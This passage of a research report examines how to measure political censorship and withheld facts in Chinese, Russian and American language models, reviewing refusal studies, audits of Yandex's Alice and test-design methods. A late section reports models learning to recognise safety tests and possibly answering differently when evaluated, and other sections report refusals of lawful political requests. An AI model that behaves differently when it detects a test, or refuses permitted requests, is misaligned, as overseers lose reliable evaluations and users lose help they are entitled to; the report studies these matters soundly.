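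To estimate γ, the tester first needs to compare the groups' abilities fairly. The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the tester can't tell from the answers alone whether one group is less able or every question is harder for it. The tester has to assume that some questions, called *anchors*, are equally hard for both groups, and uses performance on them to put the groups on a common scale. For each remaining question, the tester then checks whether equally able models from the two groups succeed equally often, and whether any difference is larger than chance would produce.

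Biased anchors distort everything measured against them. Suppose the anchors are American history questions that are each one point harder for Chinese models. The tester will underestimate those models' ability by one point. A question with a true γ of 2 will appear to have a γ of 1, and a fair question will seem to favour the Chinese models by one point. Easy arithmetic questions might avoid the national bias, but they are a poor measure of how much history a model knows. The anchors need to test the same kind of knowledge as the other questions without favouring either group, which is difficult if nearly every historical fact is about a particular country.

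Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied the method to about 100 language models, each with fewer than 20 billion weights. Their groups were language versions of the same test, not models from different countries. As anchors they used the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking changed least from one language to another. They then compared each of the other questions with its English version:

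| Test | Questions whose difficulty changed significantly | Range across languages |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 48.3% | 34–63% |
| MMLU questions | 31.8% | 21–69% |

Almost half of the arithmetic word problems became harder or easier in translation, even after allowing for the overall difficulty of each language. For those problems, the chance of a correct answer changed by about 38 percentage points. No government censors arithmetic problems, but a tester who found the same pattern in questions about Chinese politics could easily mistake a translation effect for censorship.

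A large γ therefore shows that a question needs investigation, but not why γ is large. For a question about the Tiananmen killings, Chinese models could be withholding the answer, they could have never learned it, or the Chinese translation could be unclear. When "Is Taiwan a country?" is marked by Ko's rules, much of γ could come from the answer key.

Comparing countries with this method would also require enough independent models. Many published models start from the same Qwen weights, so 20 of them might all inherit the same gap or restriction. Counting them as 20 independent models would make the result look much more certain than it is.

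## Do models from outside China withhold political facts too?

Russia's most popular chatbot withholds political facts, and Google's Gemini has also done so with its default filters on. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested whether models, most of them American, will help a user criticise a government, which is slightly different from testing whether they withhold facts. Meta funds the Board through a trust that Meta does not control.

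### Requests for criticism

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI with seven requests in March 2026. Two requests were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three were for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether a leader had done a good job, and two were for an argument or a limerick in favour of violence.

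Each request named a leader, an office, an institution or the government of one of ten places. Five of these (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively punish criticism of the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no laws against such criticism or hardly enforce them. The researchers wrote in English from an address in Australia, switched off the cloud hosts' extra filters, sent each request five times and collected 13,524 replies. They counted a neutral or flattering flyer as a refusal.

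The models refused 34% of the requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The other requests showed no such gap. Models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups, and refused more than 90% of the requests involving violence. These are the rates for flyers and limericks that the Board gives for eight of the ten models:

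| Model | Company | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |

To produce the overall averages, the remaining two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, must together have averaged refusal rates of about 45% and 66%. Leaving out DeepSeek hardly changes the result, since the eight American models refused about 16% and 34%. On this task, the Chinese models refused no more often than the average American model.

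The DeepSeek models did stand out when the researchers asked for opinions about China. DeepSeek-V3 favoured the Chinese authorities in all 60 of its answers and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84% of its 56 answers, compared with 2% of Grok 4 Fast's 60 answers.

None of the seven requests was for a fact, so the study can't show that a model withheld one. A model that won't write a flyer against the Thai king may still explain why people protest against him. Claude Opus 4 refused to write a flyer about the Chinese government but offered to discuss "different perspectives on governance" instead.

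### Why the refusals follow national laws

The Oversight Board warns of "censorship-by-proxy", in which a model extends one country's speech restrictions to users elsewhere without telling them. For example, a model might not help a group in Brisbane make a flyer for a protest against Saudi Arabia, even though Australian law allows the protest. The Board applies the term whether or not the company intends to extend the restrictions, so it is broader than "censorship" in this report, which covers only restrictions that a state requires or expects.

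Some replies did refer to foreign law. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned the laws against insulting the monarchs of Thailand and Cambodia in almost all its responses about them. But Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests for critical flyers and limericks, although Google's legal position is the same for both models. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, despite its strong protections for speech. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 47.5% of those about the other permissive places.

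Caution about the user's safety explains more. Most of the models refused flyers more often than limericks, and handing out a flyer is riskier than reciting a limerick. When models advised against joining a protest in a restrictive country, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive countries. The models may also have learned from their training text that some names, such as Taiwan, tend to appear alongside controversy. The Board could not determine which of these causes was responsible.

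The models' own explanations don't establish why they refuse a request. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president, once stating that its rule applied to any political figure, "regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

The two groups of countries differ in many ways besides their laws. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by keeping each request the same and changing only the names of the cities and the government. A lawful, peaceful activity took place in Beijing and Shanghai, in Washington and Atlanta, or in the invented towns of Kingsport and Fairhaven. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China. Concern for the user could be part of the reason, but the models were also more likely to refuse when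 a request involved organising people in support of the government, which is presumably safer than opposing it.

In a separate comparison by Liu and colleagues, the result depended heavily on which American models were included. They asked four Chinese and four American models for help with harmful acts, some of them political, such as rigging an election. The gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points wider for the political requests than for the others, but with so few models this could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference was −0.9 points.

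### Questions about politicians

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) looked for withheld facts by asking models to "Tell me about" one of 2,371 political figures. They analysed 156,486 replies in up to six languages from 14 models developed in the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel. Another language model compared each reply with the person's Wikipedia entry and classed 3.3% of the replies as refusals and 8.8% as hallucinations.

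The two Russian models, Sberbank's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT, refused most often when asked in Russian and when asked about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Qwen refused questions about people born in China more often than questions about others. Knowledge gaps would normally produce the opposite pattern, because a Russian company's model should know most about Russians. Both Russian models also gave identical refusals to different questions, which suggests a filter with a prepared message.

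Gemini was the exception among American models. With its default safety filters on, it refused more often than any other Western model, and most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. Many of these refusals were error messages from the filter. Missing knowledge is an unlikely cause, since American politicians are among the best-documented people. Gemini refused less when tested with the adjustable filters off, but that test used a different release, so the filters may not explain the whole difference.

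Some of the refusals were not censorship. When asked about Michael Collins, Gemini replied that two prominent people had that name, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut, and the grader recorded a refusal. Mistral, the French model with the next-highest refusal rate among Western models, responded to a misspelled name by saying that its knowledge ended in 2023. But Noels and colleagues also excluded all hallucinations, because they thought companies were unlikely to train models to hallucinate. If avoiding a true answer can lead a model to invent a false one, as seems to happen in Qwen3, the refusal rates leave out some of the withholding.

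The study also looked for omissions. When at least 80% of the models accused a person of a particular crime, it counted an omission for any model that described the person without mentioning that crime. Claude, YandexGPT and Baidu's Ernie had more omissions than most models, but they also wrote shorter answers. The standard depends on a mostly Western group of models, and in English, enough models agreed on a crime for only nine of the 57 people born in China.

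### Russia's Alice and the war in Ukraine

The clearest case outside China is Alice, Yandex's chatbot. In January 2026 Policy Genome, a project founded by the Ukrainian researcher Ihor Samokhodskyi, published an audit of six chatbots. It asked each of them seven questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian, including whether Ukraine had staged the 2022 massacre of civilians in Bucha. Two evaluators scored the 126 replies, according to the news site Respublica.

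*The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) reports that six of Alice's seven replies in Russian (86%) were Kremlin propaganda and none were refusals, while six of seven in English (86%) were refusals. *Russia's war in Ukraine* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that Alice mostly refused or took the Kremlin's side in Ukrainian.

Samokhodskyi also recorded Alice writing, in English, that Russian forces were responsible for the crimes in Bucha. Seconds later, a refusal replaced the answer. *I tested Russia's AI* concludes that the system "knows the truth" and was programmed to hide it. The recording is strong evidence that an output filter withheld a correct answer. It doesn't show that the model had learned the fact, because Alice might have found it on the web. It also doesn't explain the false answers in Russian, which could come from post-training or from Russian state media in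 the training text. The audit's method page is more careful than the article, and says the audit's goal is to evaluate accountability and bias, "not to prove intent or infer causality".

According to Respublica, in May 2024 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, called Yandex's model "a terrible coward" for refusing sensitive questions and threatened to have the company declared a "foreign agent". The head of the president's Human Rights Council complained that Alice was "ashamed" to say what had happened in Bucha. Yandex's director for AI development acknowledged the censorship. By 2026, Alice no longer refused the audit's questions in Russian and instead repeated the official line. Political pressure is a likely cause of this change, but that is unproven because nobody appears to have asked Alice the same questions before and after the complaints.

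DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian, but it used the Kremlin's terms in two of its seven Russian replies (29%). China's rules don't obviously require this, so Russian training text is a plausible source. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answered 86% to 95% of the questions correctly and never endorsed propaganda. In 5% to 19% of cases they presented an established fact as a matter of perspective. Grok, for example, replied that who provoked the war "depends on one's perspective". Samokhodskyi counts this as false balance, though the word "provoked", unlike "invaded", invites a discussion of motives.

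### European and Gulf models

Evidence about other countries' models is thinner, and most of it doesn't concern withheld facts. For *What does AI think about Ukraine?*, the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua and the research group OpenBabylon tested 27 open-weight models, including models from Mistral and the Bulgarian-made MamayLM. Scroll.media's *27 AI Models Tested on Ukraine* reports that the most pro-Russian model gave disinformation in nearly a third of its replies.

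Developers in the Gulf publish safety tests instead. *Jais 3* (2026), the paper on a family of models from the United Arab Emirates, judges answers to controversial questions from a government's perspective and from an opposition's. Five Jais 3 models scored above 98% for safety from both perspectives. Every model in the comparison scored lower from the government's perspective, by about 20 percentage points for one version of Qatar's Fanar. A true statement about a government's abuses could well lose marks from the government's perspective, so near-perfect scores from both may only mean that the answers offend neither side.

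Fanar's developers also have a filter, described in *FanarGuard* (2025), that gives its lowest score to replies that dismiss Islamic teachings or Middle Eastern norms. They state this cultural standard openly, but the published criteria don't show whether the filter also removes facts.

### How far the cases are alike

American models sometimes withhold or slant political answers, but the evidence suggests they do so less than Chinese or Russian ones. On Pan and Xu's questions about China, the Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the time and the American ones less than 3%. Alice gave the Kremlin's account of a war in six out of seven answers, while no Western chatbot endorsed it.

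The causes differ as well. Chinese law requires companies to restrict political content and to submit their services for review, and Russian officials have threatened Yandex in public. The documented American cases point to companies or to training data:

| Case | Likely cause | What the company discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude declines to give political opinions | Anthropic's choice | It publishes its aim of political even-handedness |
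| Gemini 3 Flash declines to give political opinions | Probably Google's choice | Google has announced no comparable policy |
| Gemini's filter blocks descriptions of politicians | Google's default setting | Developers can change the setting, but app users can't |
| American models praise China more in Chinese | Largely state media in the training text | Companies rarely publish their training data |
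| An Nvidia model gives Communist Party positions | Possibly training records written by Chinese models | Nvidia's documentation lists the records |

None of these cases shows an American official shaping an answer. However, the Oversight Board examined only what the models wrote, so it could not have detected a private request from a government. It wants AI companies to publish such requests, as some social media companies do, and to tell users when a law or policy has affected an answer. Users in every country would benefit, since neither DeepSeek's filter nor Claude's supposed rule about world leaders gives an accurate reason for a refusal.

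### A set of questions that is sensitive in more than one country

Many tests cover only topics that are sensitive in China, which makes it hard to compare how much models from different countries withhold. Qiu and colleagues, for example, took all their sensitive topics from material censored in China. Alice could discuss every one of them accurately and still claim that the Bucha massacre was staged. If models mostly withhold facts about their own country, as the Russian models, DeepSeek and Qwen seem to, such a test will miss most of what models from other countries withhold.

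A symmetrical set would include documented facts that are awkward in each country whose models are under test:

| Country | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| China | Who received the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010? | Liu Xiaobo |
| Russia | Whose forces killed civilians in Bucha in 2022? | Russia's |
| Saudi Arabia | Who killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018? | Saudi government agents |
| United States | Who won the presidential election in 2020? | Joe Biden |

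Every model would get every question, so a question that is sensitive for one country's models would be about a foreign country for the rest. The test includes the American question because companies may avoid election disputes, not because a law forbids the answer.

It is hard to find questions that are equally sensitive in different countries. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, used a DeepSeek model to adapt prompts about Chinese taboos to the United States, France, Russia, Italy and Israel. They added posts that Twitter had removed or withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia, for a total of 3,600 prompts. Refusal rates did not correspond to the country where a model was developed. Meta's small Llama 3.1 refused 63% of prompts, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 39%, GPT-4o 37% and a Llama model retrained on DeepSeek's output 26%.

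When a model rewrites a question about Tibetan independence to be about a French region, the new question isn't as sensitive in France as the original is in China. The removed posts are a better guide to what is restricted in each place, although some restrictions don't hide facts. For instance, Germany bans Holocaust denial, and a model that refuses to write it withholds nothing true. The prompts about India can't be used to learn how Indian companies restrict their models, because Yadav and colleagues tested no Indian model.

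People who know each country should therefore choose the questions and check the answers. The research group MJRC similarly had experts score free AI assistants on national topics in 15 countries. Reviewers may even have to decide which dates to accept. When Russia Matters asked chatbots what year the war between Russia and Ukraine began, Claude, Mistral and Alice answered 2022, while the Ukrainian chatbot Lapathoniia answered 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea. A fair answer key would accept either year if the response explained which event it was counting from.

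## How can a comparison be designed to separate the causes?

Testers should decide what they want to claim before they write any questions, because different claims need different evidence. A few hundred questions can test the claim that model C states fewer facts about Chinese politics than model U, and that the gap is wider than on comparable subjects that nobody censors. The claim that Chinese models withhold more than American ones is about two groups of models, so asking more questions can't make up for testing too few models.

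Liu and colleagues had this problem when comparing four Chinese models with four American ones. Eight models can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, and if nationality made no difference, the split by country should give a difference similar to the others. The difference was at least as large as the real one in 17 of the 70 splits, which gives the p-value of 0.24 reported earlier. With two models per country, there are only six possible splits, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in six. With three per country, it would occur one time in 20.

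### Pairing the questions

Each sensitive question needs a control that asks for the same kind of fact, from about the same time, about an equally obscure subject that no government restricts. A tester might pair the sensitive question "Who won the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize?" with the control "Who won the 2012 Nobel Prize in Literature?", since both prizes went to Chinese writers, Liu Xiaobo and Mo Yan. Pan and Xu's 30 less sensitive questions are weaker controls because they aren't matched to particular sensitive ones.

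Obscurity is the hardest feature to match. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that page views on English Wikipedia correlated at 0.77 with how well models recognised a subject, based on 78 questions. The number of language editions covering the subject correlated at only 0.50. Fame also helped models with names much more than with dates, so a tester should match questions about dates with other questions about dates. *LMEnt* (2025) found that how often the subject and the answer appear together in the training text is a better predictor than page views. Companies rarely publish that text, but a tester could count these joint appearances in a public collection such as CulturaX.

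Poor matching can look like censorship. According to *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), models recall more facts when they are larger and when the topic is more common in training text. The effect of obscurity also varies between models, as *Beyond Questions* (2026) shows:

| Model | Facts recalled, least popular subjects | Facts recalled, most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.2% | 38.7% |
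| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.4% | 36.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.5% | 8.1% |

If the sensitive questions were all about unpopular subjects and the controls were all about popular ones, GPT-5.4 would score 14.5 points lower on the sensitive questions than on the controls, while Llama 4 Scout would score less than one point lower. A tester could wrongly attribute the difference to political restrictions on GPT-5.4.

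A comparison also needs enough controls. Qiu and colleagues had only 20, and DeepSeek-R1's answers dropped the subject on none of them, compared with 11% of the sensitive topics. But if the true rate for controls were also 11%, a sample of 20 would still show no failures about 10% of the time. The prompts were also worded differently, as the sensitive ones asked about a "social issue in China" and the control ones left out "in China".

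When the test concerns requests for help rather than facts, the tester can make the pairs almost identical, as Liu and colleagues did when they changed only the setting. Kimi, for example, helped to organise a lawful petition in Canada but directed a user in China to official channels. These are the refusal rates in English:

| Models | China | Foreign country | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
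| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The American models also refused more often when the request was about China, so part of the Chinese models' 62-point gap may come from something other than Chinese censorship, such as concern for the user's safety. Subtracting the American models' gap leaves about 39 points. Swapping one place for another is harder to do cleanly with factual questions, because the facts change too. Yadav and colleagues suggest removing the political content from a prompt and checking whether refusals fall, but this can also remove whatever made the request risky.

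### Asking the questions

Native speakers should write both the sensitive and the control question in each pair, in every language tested, because translation can make a question harder or easier. The questions should ask for the same facts in each language. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), a study of how models recall words, used different items in English and Chinese, and cautions that its results reflect differences between the two datasets as much as between the two languages. The safest comparison is therefore between sensitive and control questions in the same language. A tester can then check whether the gap in results between them is wider in Chinese than in English.

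Pan and Xu point out that the labels in a question might also change how much a model censors, such as calling Ai Weiwei a "pro-democracy activist" rather than an "artist". A tester can write several versions of each question and vary its control question in the same way.

Testers can find out where a restriction operates by putting the same questions to the company's app, its programming interface and, where possible, the downloaded weights, all with web search off. *R1dacted* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 censored answers even when the researchers ran it on their own machines, so the filters on DeepSeek's service can't be the only cause. Tests that use only a programming interface can miss some restrictions. When Pan and Xu tried Baidu's Ernie Bot by hand, some questions made the service erase the whole conversation from the chat history.

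Each attempt should start a new conversation, with the questions in random order. Ten attempts per question would show whether a model answers consistently, but asking 100 questions ten times each would not give 1,000 independent results. Different wordings of the same question aren't independent either, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats all versions of a question as one unit when it calculates uncertainty.

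The same study also compares two sets of replies from a single model, where the true difference is zero. If a test finds a large difference there, the test is faulty. A tester could also check whether the test detects a known effect, for instance by instructing a model to withhold ten particular facts.

### Marking the replies

Graders should first classify each reply as an answer, refusal, evasion, official-line answer, admission of ignorance or error message, and only then judge whether it is true. Otherwise, they may put a refusal and a false statement in the same category. For example, DeepSeek's programming interface sometimes returned the words "Content Exists Risk" to Qiu and colleagues. A grader can tell from this message that the service imposed a block, but not what the model knew.

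A study that counts only refusals can miss much of what models withhold. Noels and colleagues found that models tended to either refuse or leave out important facts, and few did both often. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models evaded political requests in 23% of their replies in Chinese and 2% of those in English. When only explicit refusals were counted, the gap between requests about China and requests about foreign countries was 42 points smaller in Chinese than in English. Counting evasions as failures too reduced that difference but did not eliminate it.

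The graders should not know which model wrote a reply. It helps to use graders from more than one country, but the panel for *Model Audit* had five American models and only one Chinese one, so the American models could always outvote it. Six graders also don't necessarily provide six independent opinions, because AI graders tend to make the same mistakes (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 2026).

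People therefore need to check a random sample of replies, including some on which all the AI graders agreed. Liu and colleagues had two people code 480 replies without seeing the AI graders' decisions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.94 between the AI graders' verdict and the human one, and 0.89 between the two people. These figures are for recognising refusals, and graders may agree less about whether a reply is misleading.

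When a model fails a question, the tester should try the hidden-knowledge methods described earlier on the controls as well as the sensitive questions, because uncensored models also often fail to recall facts they have learned. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had learned a fact, they gave it the text leading up to that fact and asked it to continue the text or answer a question. The leading models had learned 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 25% to 33% when asked in the ordinary way without reasoning first. Recovering a fact about Tiananmen therefore shows that the model had learned it, but does not show that political training caused the original failure.

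### A worked example

Suppose a tester puts 100 sensitive questions and 100 matched controls to a Chinese model, C, and an American model, U. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Model C | Model U | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, sensitive questions | 40% | 75% | 35 points |
| Correct, control questions | 70% | 80% | 10 points |

The controls suggest that C is about 10 points weaker for reasons unrelated to the sensitive subjects. Subtracting those 10 points from the 35 leaves 25 points specific to the sensitive questions. Statisticians call this result a *difference in differences*.

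If the four scores came from independent samples, the standard error would be

√[(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 100] ≈ 0.09,

or about 9 points. The 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 7 to 43 points. The difference is probably real, then, but it could be small or very large.

The tester can get a more precise result by comparing the models question by question, because both answer the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the formulas. Suppose that only U answers correctly on 38 sensitive questions and 16 controls, and only C answers correctly on three sensitive questions and six controls. The standard error then falls to 7 points and the interval narrows to about 11 to 39. To get a margin of 10 points either way, the tester would need about 190 questions of each kind, compared with about 310 if the samples were independent.

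These intervals are still approximate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The formulas also leave out grading errors. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ignoring the choice of AI grader and the wording of its instructions made standard errors 53% to 70% too small. If the 9-point standard error in the example were 53% too small, the true value would be 19 points and the interval would include zero. Messing's figures come from judgements about safety and ideology, so the problem is probably less severe when the grader only has to check a name.

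Suppose the tester applies hidden-knowledge methods to C's 60 failures on the sensitive questions and recovers 36 of the facts. If C didn't guess them, it had learned at least 36 facts that it left out or misstated in its ordinary replies. The other 24 failures remain unexplained.

The tester then does the same for the other failures:

| | C, sensitive | C, control | U, sensitive | U, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
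| Correct at first | 40 | 70 | 75 | 80 |
| Failed, then recovered | 36 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Failed, not recovered | 24 | 18 | 15 | 12 |

The tester recovered 24 more facts from C on the sensitive questions than on the controls, and two more from U, a difference of 22 points. The number of facts that the tester could not recover was also higher on the sensitive questions, by six for C and three for U, a difference of three points. So 22 of the original 25 points come from facts that the models had learned, and three from failures that remain unexplained.

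If the tester had recovered 30 facts from C's control questions instead of 12, that would mean C had learned all the control facts it failed to state. A general problem with recall could then explain much of C's result on the sensitive questions.

### Where the subtraction can go wrong

The calculation assumes that, without political restrictions, C would also trail U by 10 points on the sensitive questions. That may be false, because state censorship also shapes the training text. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) calls the result "censorship bias". For example, Liu Xiaobo and Mo Yan may be about equally well known in English, but Chinese websites contain far more about Mo Yan. The 25 points therefore reflect both withholding and knowledge gaps.

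Recovering the missing facts only partly solves this. Calderon and colleagues found that the leading models had learned rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but their recall of rare facts was often more than 25 points lower. If censorship makes a fact rare, a model may have learned it but have trouble recalling it, even if the model was never trained to avoid the subject. This could account for some of the 22 points.

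A tester could choose controls that are as rare in Chinese text as the censored facts, such as facts about a minor foreign writer. This would better estimate how much the model's own training restricts its answers. However, it would also remove from the comparison the effect of censorship on the training text, which matters to someone who only wants to know how many facts a user will get. Ideally, the tester would also use controls that are not matched for rarity and report the two sets of results separately.

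The controls may also trigger the restrictions they are meant to avoid. When CEIAS asked about political opposition in other countries, Kimi K2.5 inserted official Chinese rhetoric in 69% of its replies. Failures like these lower the control score and make the restriction look smaller. If 10 of C's 30 failed controls had this cause, its control score without the restriction would be 80%, the same as U's, and the part of the gap specific to sensitive subjects would be 35 points instead of 25.

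Controls on non-political subjects, such as sport or geology, can help to detect this, though they may match less well in other ways. A tester can also look for official phrases in the replies to control questions and check for differential item functioning to find pairs whose results differ from the rest.

### Whether the model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may answer differently from how it would answer an ordinary user. In June 2026, the Singapore laboratory Neo Research reported that Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu had gone from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models within a few months (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*). *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for test recognition and Claude 4.5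 Opus nearly 80%.

Neo Research used fictional scenarios in which something threatened the model's goals or continued operation. A model may recognise these as tests much more easily than a simple question about Liu Xiaobo, so the percentages don't apply directly to political questions. It is also hard to predict how recognising a test would change a political answer. A Chinese model might give the official line if it inferred that a regulator was testing it, or a franker answer if it inferred that a foreign researcher was.

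The answer format can make a test more obvious, as the yes-or-no format did in Ozerov's experiment. The experiment doesn't show whether recognising the test changed the models' answers. A yes-or-no format also prevents a model from qualifying its answer, which could change the result by itself.

Answer format may matter less for factual questions than for value judgements. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared multiple-choice and free-text answers to one day's news questions. Multiple choice produced higher accuracy, but the models' ranking stayed much the same. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) tested value judgements. None of the 11 models differed significantly from human judgements when they used a rating scale, but nine did when they answered in their own words.

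The main test should therefore use free-text questions worded as ordinary users would write them, with the sensitive ones scattered among everyday requests. Asking a random subset again in yes-or-no form would show how much the format affects the answers. Testers can also search a model's written reasoning for references to a test, but a model may recognise an evaluation without saying so, as Anthropic warns when discussing its own audits.

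### From results to causes

For each pattern of results, the table lists the cause it supports and the evidence that would overturn that reading. No pattern alone shows that a government wanted the fact withheld. Showing that requires evidence from outside the test, such as a law, a regulator's instructions or a company's training documents.

| Pattern of results | Cause it supports | What would overturn the reading |
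|---|---|---|
| The model does equally badly on sensitive and control questions | General weakness | The controls trigger the same restrictions |
| The weights give the right answer but the app does not | A filter or another part of the service | The app runs a different version of the model |
| The weights fail too, and the tester recovers many more facts on sensitive questions than on controls | Withholding, probably from post-training | The model guessed the answers, or equally rare uncensored facts show the same pattern |
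| No method recovers the fact in any language | Knowledge gap | A better method recovers it, or the version from before post-training states it |
| The model answers correctly in English but not in Chinese, on controls as well as sensitive questions | Trouble recalling facts across languages | The gap between languages is much wider on the sensitive questions |
| The model invents a different answer each time, and no method recovers the true one | Fabrication caused by a knowledge gap | The model gives the true answer under other conditions |
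| The model repeats a false claim that is common in its likely training text | Learned falsehood | The model also states the true version under other conditions |
| The model refuses a request about China but accepts the same request about an invented place | A restriction specific to China | Models from other countries show an equally large gap |
| The model gives the official line only when it must answer yes or no | An effect of the format or of recognising the test | The official line also appears in free-text answers to ordinary users |

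## When can the results guide purchasing and foreign policy?

A test can guide a purchase if it covers the questions, languages and access route that the buyer's staff will use. Foreign policy usually rests on broader claims about all the models from a developer or a country, and few tests support such claims. Governments have used model comparisons in both areas since 2025.

### How governments use the tests

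President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. When CAISI published its comparison of DeepSeek and American models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI had tested models from only one foreign company, so its results can't support a claim about foreign AI in general. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* quotes Congressman Darin LaHood, who hoped the findings would win votes for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

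A few months earlier, the State and Commerce Departments had put a standard set of questions to Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1 in Chinese and English. Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) reports, based on an internal memo, that the Chinese models were more likely than American ones to support positions such as Beijing's claims in the South China Sea. This comparison measures agreement with those positions, not whether the models' answers were true. A State Department official said the government might publish the results to raise awareness of the risks.

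*Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*, a chapter of the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's 2026 security report, describes DeepSeek's answers about Estonia and its neighbours. When the service asked about Russia's attack on Ukraine, about 80% of the answer consisted of official Chinese talking points, although the question did not mention China. DeepSeek's accounts of Estonia's return to independence in 1991 and the riots of 2007 were fairly neutral, but its answers about recent events were more evasive.

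Models often have less information about recent events, so a knowledge gap could explain some of the evasion, but not why DeepSeek stated China's position without being asked. In one answer DeepSeek used "we" when describing Chinese policy, and the service concluded that it had copied text from official statements. But a model trained on many such statements could also write "we" without copying any of them.

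The Estonian service does not state which version of DeepSeek it tested, how it reached the model, how many questions it asked or which "Western AI systems" it used for comparison. These details matter because another test had a different result. When the service asked whether Russia had committed crimes in Bucha, DeepSeek said it could not answer, but Policy Genome's audit found DeepSeek's English and Ukrainian answers about the war accurate. The results could both be right if the testers used different versions or settings, but nobody can check this without the missing details.

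### What American purchasing rules rest on

American rules on truthful models apply to models from every country. The bans on Chinese models rest on who made them and on security.

The main truthfulness rule comes from the White House budget office. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) directs agencies to require "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in new contracts for language models. The Department of Energy (2026) has since sent its purchasing staff instructions on the rule. The rule expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

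Sellers have to provide an acceptable use policy, model documentation, user guides and a way to report bad answers, but not the results of a truthfulness test. An agency may also ask for test scores in several languages and for details of what the developer changed to comply with a foreign government's regulations. A buyer of a Chinese model would want this information, but agencies don't have to ask for it. Agencies also don't have to apply the contract requirements to models they obtain under a free open-source licence, as they could with many Chinese models, although Vought tells them to check such models before using them.

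The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, added an AI contract clause that took effect in October 2026. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describes the clause's main purpose as protecting government data. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause also requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factually. The government may test the model for truthfulness and suspend it at any time, and the contractor has seven days to report a change that makes the model's answers materially less truthful.

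EPIC, a privacy organisation, objected that an earlier draft of the clause required "historical accuracy" and "objectivity" without explaining how to measure them. GSA has since removed most of the language about unbiased AI, but the final clause still requires objectivity and lets the government choose the tests. An official could comply by scoring models against documented facts or against a list of approved positions.

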